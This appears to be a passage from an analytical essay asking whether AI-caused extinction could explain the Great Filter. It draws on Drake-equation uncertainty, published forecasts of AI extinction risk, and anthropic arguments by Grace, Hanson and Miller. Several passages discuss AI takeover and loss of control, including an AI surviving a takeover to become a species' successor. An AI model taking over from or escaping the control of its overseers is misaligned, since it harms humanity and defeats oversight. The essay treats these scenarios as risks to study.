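A shared cause has to affect species with different bodies, politics and technical histories. Physics and chemistry are the most promising places to look for one because they are the same everywhere. Bostrom proposed the "vulnerable world hypothesis", that some level of technology makes devastation extremely likely unless a civilization greatly changes how it governs itself. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) discusses this idea. If there is an easy way to destroy a biosphere, and capable AI almost always finds it, civilizations everywhere could become vulnerable at a similar stage.

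However, some of the worst known possibilities would depend on local conditions. The greenhouse gases that could make Earth uninhabitable might make a colder planet comfortably warm. Mirror bacteria are dangerous to life that uses molecules of one handedness, but other biospheres might have different defences.

Biotechnology may be the best example of a danger that every evolved species would create for itself. Sotos reasoned that evolution requires a way of passing on information, such as genes, and that no such process can be perfect. Every evolved species should therefore have inherited diseases, and an intelligent species that wants to survive should try to cure them. The knowledge needed to cure genetic diseases can also be used to cause them. Sotos added that medical advances would first produce a large, dense and mobile population, as they did on Earth, so contagious diseases could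 spread easily.

This argument could extend to AI, since a species looking for cures would want machines that help find them. The argument explains why the means of destruction might be universal, but not why every species would use them. Sotos also cited Joshua Cooper, who expected biotechnology and spaceflight to usually develop at about the same time. If they do, many civilizations might have little time to destroy themselves before some of their members could live elsewhere.

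*The Lethal Reality Hypothesis* proposes a political cause, "extinctive pressure", in which competition and optimization make extinction the default outcome for any civilization, whatever the threat. In one example, a monster asleep in the Pacific will wake in about 200 years and destroy humanity unless people coordinate and spend a large but affordable sum to stop it. A rival who contributes nothing can put everything into getting ahead, so a civilization might fail to prevent a danger it knows about.

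A critical commenter on the same post questions this combination of nearly perfect competition and a button that lets anyone destroy everything. In a world where armies constantly used nuclear and biological weapons, everyone would have bunkers and defences against disease. A technology would have to be rather specific to be able to destroy the whole world but not be aimed at one enemy. The commenter adds that a civilization that spends a fixed share of its income on safety will spend more as it gets richer, and that not every species has to be competitive. A planet might have had a single government for thousands of years before anyone there built a computer.

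*The Gaia Filter* proposes a psychological cause. It claims that any intelligent species that evolved within an ecosystem will come to care about that ecosystem's health, because its ancestors depended on it to survive. The evidence is research on humans, who tend to be drawn to nature and distressed by its destruction. But humans who share this tendency disagree about how much to give up for nature, so even if the tendency is common among other intelligent species, it would not guarantee that they all meet the same fate.

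The order in which species invent things may be the hardest condition to satisfy. On Earth, AI is gaining dangerous capabilities before robots can maintain power stations and chip factories. A species that had automated its mines and factories centuries before it built intelligent software would not have this gap. Its AI could probably survive a takeover as soon as it was capable of one, and would then be the species' successor.

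AI may usually improve faster than the machinery it needs, as it has on Earth, because software can be copied almost at once, whereas robots have to be built one at a time. But if even one civilization in a thousand developed the machinery first, this route could account for a factor of no more than about 1,000 in the Great Filter.

### How much remains to be explained

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that an empty sky should not be very surprising. They thought that supposing 99% of other civilizations annihilated themselves would do little to explain the silence. They also complained that people consider universal self-destruction because it would explain the silence, without independent reasons to believe it. This criticism only partly applies to AI, since many researchers fear it for reasons unrelated to the Fermi question. But those reasons concern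 humanity and provide little evidence about what happens everywhere else.

They mainly criticized how people use the Drake equation. The equation estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to the number of years a civilization remains detectable. Most people put in one best guess for each factor, as though they knew its value exactly.

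In a toy example from Sandberg and colleagues' paper, nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilization at each star, and each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10^−44. But when they drew each factor at random from its range, 21.45% of the simulated galaxies were empty, because a few low draws are enough to make the product tiny for every star in the galaxy.

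This has the same effect as the shared cause. The unknown fact that applies everywhere could be how hard it is for life to start, rather than how dangerous AI is.

Sandberg and colleagues then took published estimates of the real factors and recombined them at random. Although 64% of the published totals were above 100 civilizations, the recombined estimates gave a 30% chance that the expected number in our galaxy was less than one and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

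These percentages probably understate the uncertainty, because most published estimates ignore how little anyone knows about the origin of life. Sandberg and colleagues thought the share of suitable planets on which life begins was uncertain by at least 200 powers of ten. Estimates of how long a civilization remains detectable ranged from 50 years to about 10 billion years, or a little over 8 powers of ten. An early death also prevents a civilization from expanding, besides shortening the time it is detectable, but the origin of life alone could still easily account for a filter of 24 powers of ten.

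Uncertainty over such a wide range does not show that life is rare. The lowest estimates come from comparing the origin of life to a random search through a huge number of molecular arrangements. Proteins would take far longer than the age of the universe to fold by random search, yet they fold quickly because evolution has selected ones that do. Sandberg and colleagues thought that an equivalent shortcut before evolution began would require a speculative process of self-organization. If chemists found such a process, the case for rare life would be weaker.

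Finding life elsewhere in the solar system would also weaken it. Bostrom hoped that probes would find Mars sterile, because independent life there would suggest that life starts easily and that more of the filter lies ahead. If a discovery were ten times as likely when civilizations are common as when they are rare, it would raise the probability of the shared cause in the example above from 9% to 50%. Finding bacteria might have a smaller effect, since complex cells could still be the hard step, but finding a vertebrate fossil might have a larger one.

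### What people estimate for humanity

Several groups and individuals have estimated the chance that AI will destroy humanity. The tournament figures below are medians from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The survey figure is the median from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Toby Ord's estimate is from his book *The Precipice*. Fortune (2026) reported the most recent estimate, which is from Anthropic's head of alignment.

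| Who | Outcome | Estimate | Powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction through AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.002 |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction through AI by 2100 | 3% | 0.013 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power | 5% | 0.02 |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI within a century | 10% | 0.05 |
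| Geoffrey Hinton, 2024 | Extinction through AI within 30 years | 10–20% | 0.05–0.1 |
| Anthropic's head of alignment, 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | over 10% | over 0.05 |

Later evidence has not narrowed this disagreement. Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, had previously given an estimate of 10%. The median estimate in AI Impacts' survey was 5% in both 2022 and 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together forecasters who were worried about AI and others who were not, but after weeks of discussion their median estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 were still 20% and 0.12%. Both groups in the 2022 tournament had underestimated how quickly AI would improve, so their estimates of extinction risk may be out of date.

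Most of these estimates are too low to make AI the Great Filter, even if they apply to every civilization. They also include disasters in which the AI survives. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes fears that people will use powerful AI as a weapon or lose control of it. A working AI could remain in either case, so the chance of a no-successor catastrophe must be lower than the total.

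However, most of the estimates only count catastrophes before a certain date, and a filter could act later. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* points out that the risk this century depends on how likely people are to create superintelligence by 2100 and how likely a catastrophe is afterwards. A low estimate might therefore only mean that the forecaster expects superintelligence to arrive late. A constant risk of 10% a decade would add up to 65% over a century, but it would take about 660 years to reach 99.9%, by which time AI would almost certainly be able to survive without people.

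A forecast for one planet also doesn't show how the forecaster thinks other planets would fare. Someone who says 20% may believe that humanity is unusually reckless or careful. They may also be unsure whether AI is dangerous for everyone. It would be more informative to ask forecasters how many of 1,000 civilizations at our stage would die this way, and how confident they are that the number would not be all 1,000.

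### Grace's argument that the filter is ahead

The self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to worlds with more people in our position, is the strongest reason to favour a late filter. In the earlier example, the shared cause was ten times less likely than rare life once we had taken the empty sky into account. But about 1,000 times as many civilizations reach our stage if AI kills them later than if life is rare. Applying this weight makes the shared cause a hundred times more likely than rare life and raises its probability from 9% to 99%.

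Grace illustrated the self-indication assumption with a coin toss that creates one person on tails and two on heads. Under this assumption, someone who knows only this, and that they exist, should consider heads twice as likely as tails. Many people think the two outcomes should remain equally likely. In Bostrom's best-known objection, a "presumptuous philosopher" tells physicists not to bother testing two theories of the universe because one implies a trillion times more observers and is therefore almost certainly true.

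Rejecting the rule may not be enough to avoid Grace's conclusion. In her undergraduate thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), Grace compared three popular principles for anthropic reasoning, at most one of which can be correct. Two of them always implied that people had underestimated the risk of extinction. The third, the self-sampling assumption, usually did too, but its results depended on the details of the model.

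*SIA and the Two Dimensional Doomsday Argument*, another post by Grace, explains that the self-sampling assumption favours worlds in which a larger share of people could be you. This assumption leads to the older "doomsday argument" that we would be surprisingly early if humanity had a vast future. The self-indication assumption cancels that argument, because a longer future for humanity does not change how many people are in our exact position. Easier early steps do increase that number, so the self-indication assumption still favours a late filter. *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* began as an objection to Grace's argument, but its author later added a note accepting that the argument works.

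In *Very Bad News*, Hanson responded to Grace by "drastically" increasing his estimate of existential risk. Later that year, in *Beware Future Filters*, he considered which known dangers could be a late filter. He ruled out fast-spreading grey goo for the same reason he ruled out an expanding AI. That left slow-spreading grey goo, engineered pandemics, sudden extreme climate change, nuclear war, a world government that ends growth, and hostile aliens. All of them seemed unlikely to him, and he doubted they would prevent other primates or mammals from evolving intelligence again.

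Hanson still thought that almost all of the filter was probably behind us, but he was unwilling to risk humanity's future on that belief. He recommended building refuges, because a disease or a nuclear winter cannot search for the people inside. The same is true of any AI-caused disaster in which the AI has already stopped working, and a few civilizations with good refuges would be enough to undermine the case that such disasters are the filter.

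The main reply to Grace starts from her own premise, the self-indication assumption, and reaches the opposite conclusion. A civilization that spread through space might have enough computing power to simulate enormous numbers of people who believe they live on a young planet under an empty sky. If one such civilization simulated a billion worlds like ours, they would contain a million times as many people in our apparent position as 1,000 civilizations that AI destroyed. The self-indication assumption would then favour the hypothesis that a civilization does spread through space, and would imply that we are probably in one of its simulations.

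Grace's argument is therefore self-undermining, according to a comment on *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, which models how expanding civilizations would fill the universe. The model's author agreed and reported that the assumption does not imply doom once the model includes simulations of people like us. A comment under *Very Bad News* says that Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman largely dismissed Grace's conclusion for a similar reason.

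Even if this reply is right, people in a simulation might never reach the stars either, since simulating a whole colonized galaxy would take much more computing power than simulating one planet, and whoever ran the simulation might stop it early. If we knew we were not in a simulation, the self-indication assumption would again favour a filter ahead. Someone who thinks they are probably simulated might therefore still prepare for a late filter if they also think their choices matter far more outside a simulation.

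Grace's argument also favours every other explanation in which many civilizations reach our stage and leave no visible trace, such as those in which they die from causes other than AI or decide to stay at home. If AI catastrophes with no surviving successor made up a fifth of the probability of a late filter before we consider the argument, they would still make up about a fifth afterwards, provided that the other explanations allow similar numbers of civilizations at our stage.

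### When evidence for two dangers is reassuring

In *When two existential risks are better than one* (2019), the economist James Miller considered someone who finds the evidence for a late filter and the evidence for a dangerous, expanding AI equally convincing. He pointed out that the two dangers are anti-correlated, meaning that if a late filter will kill us, an expanding AI probably won't. In his models, people know that at most one of the dangers is real, and good evidence for both could justify more optimism than good evidence for only one.

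A simple example (not one of Miller's) shows how this can happen. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a late filter will kill us, a 10% chance that an expanding AI will, and an 80% chance that we are safe. Our methods for detecting dangers are equally likely to be perfect or useless. Perfect methods always warn us about a real danger and never about a false one, while useless methods warn us about each danger half of the time, at random. If we get a warning only about the filter, our chance of being safe falls to 57%. If we get both warnings, the methods must be useless, because at most one danger can be real. We should then ignore the warnings, which puts our chance of being safe back at 80%.

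This reassurance is weaker if AI can destroy a civilization without leaving a successor, since that would be both an AI disaster and a late filter. Suppose this has a 5% chance of happening to us, which reduces the initial chance of safety to 75%, and that perfect methods would give both warnings if it were going to happen. Two warnings then no longer prove that the methods are useless, and our chance of being safe falls to 62.5%. That is better than the 54% chance after a warning about the filter alone, but worse than the chance with no warning.
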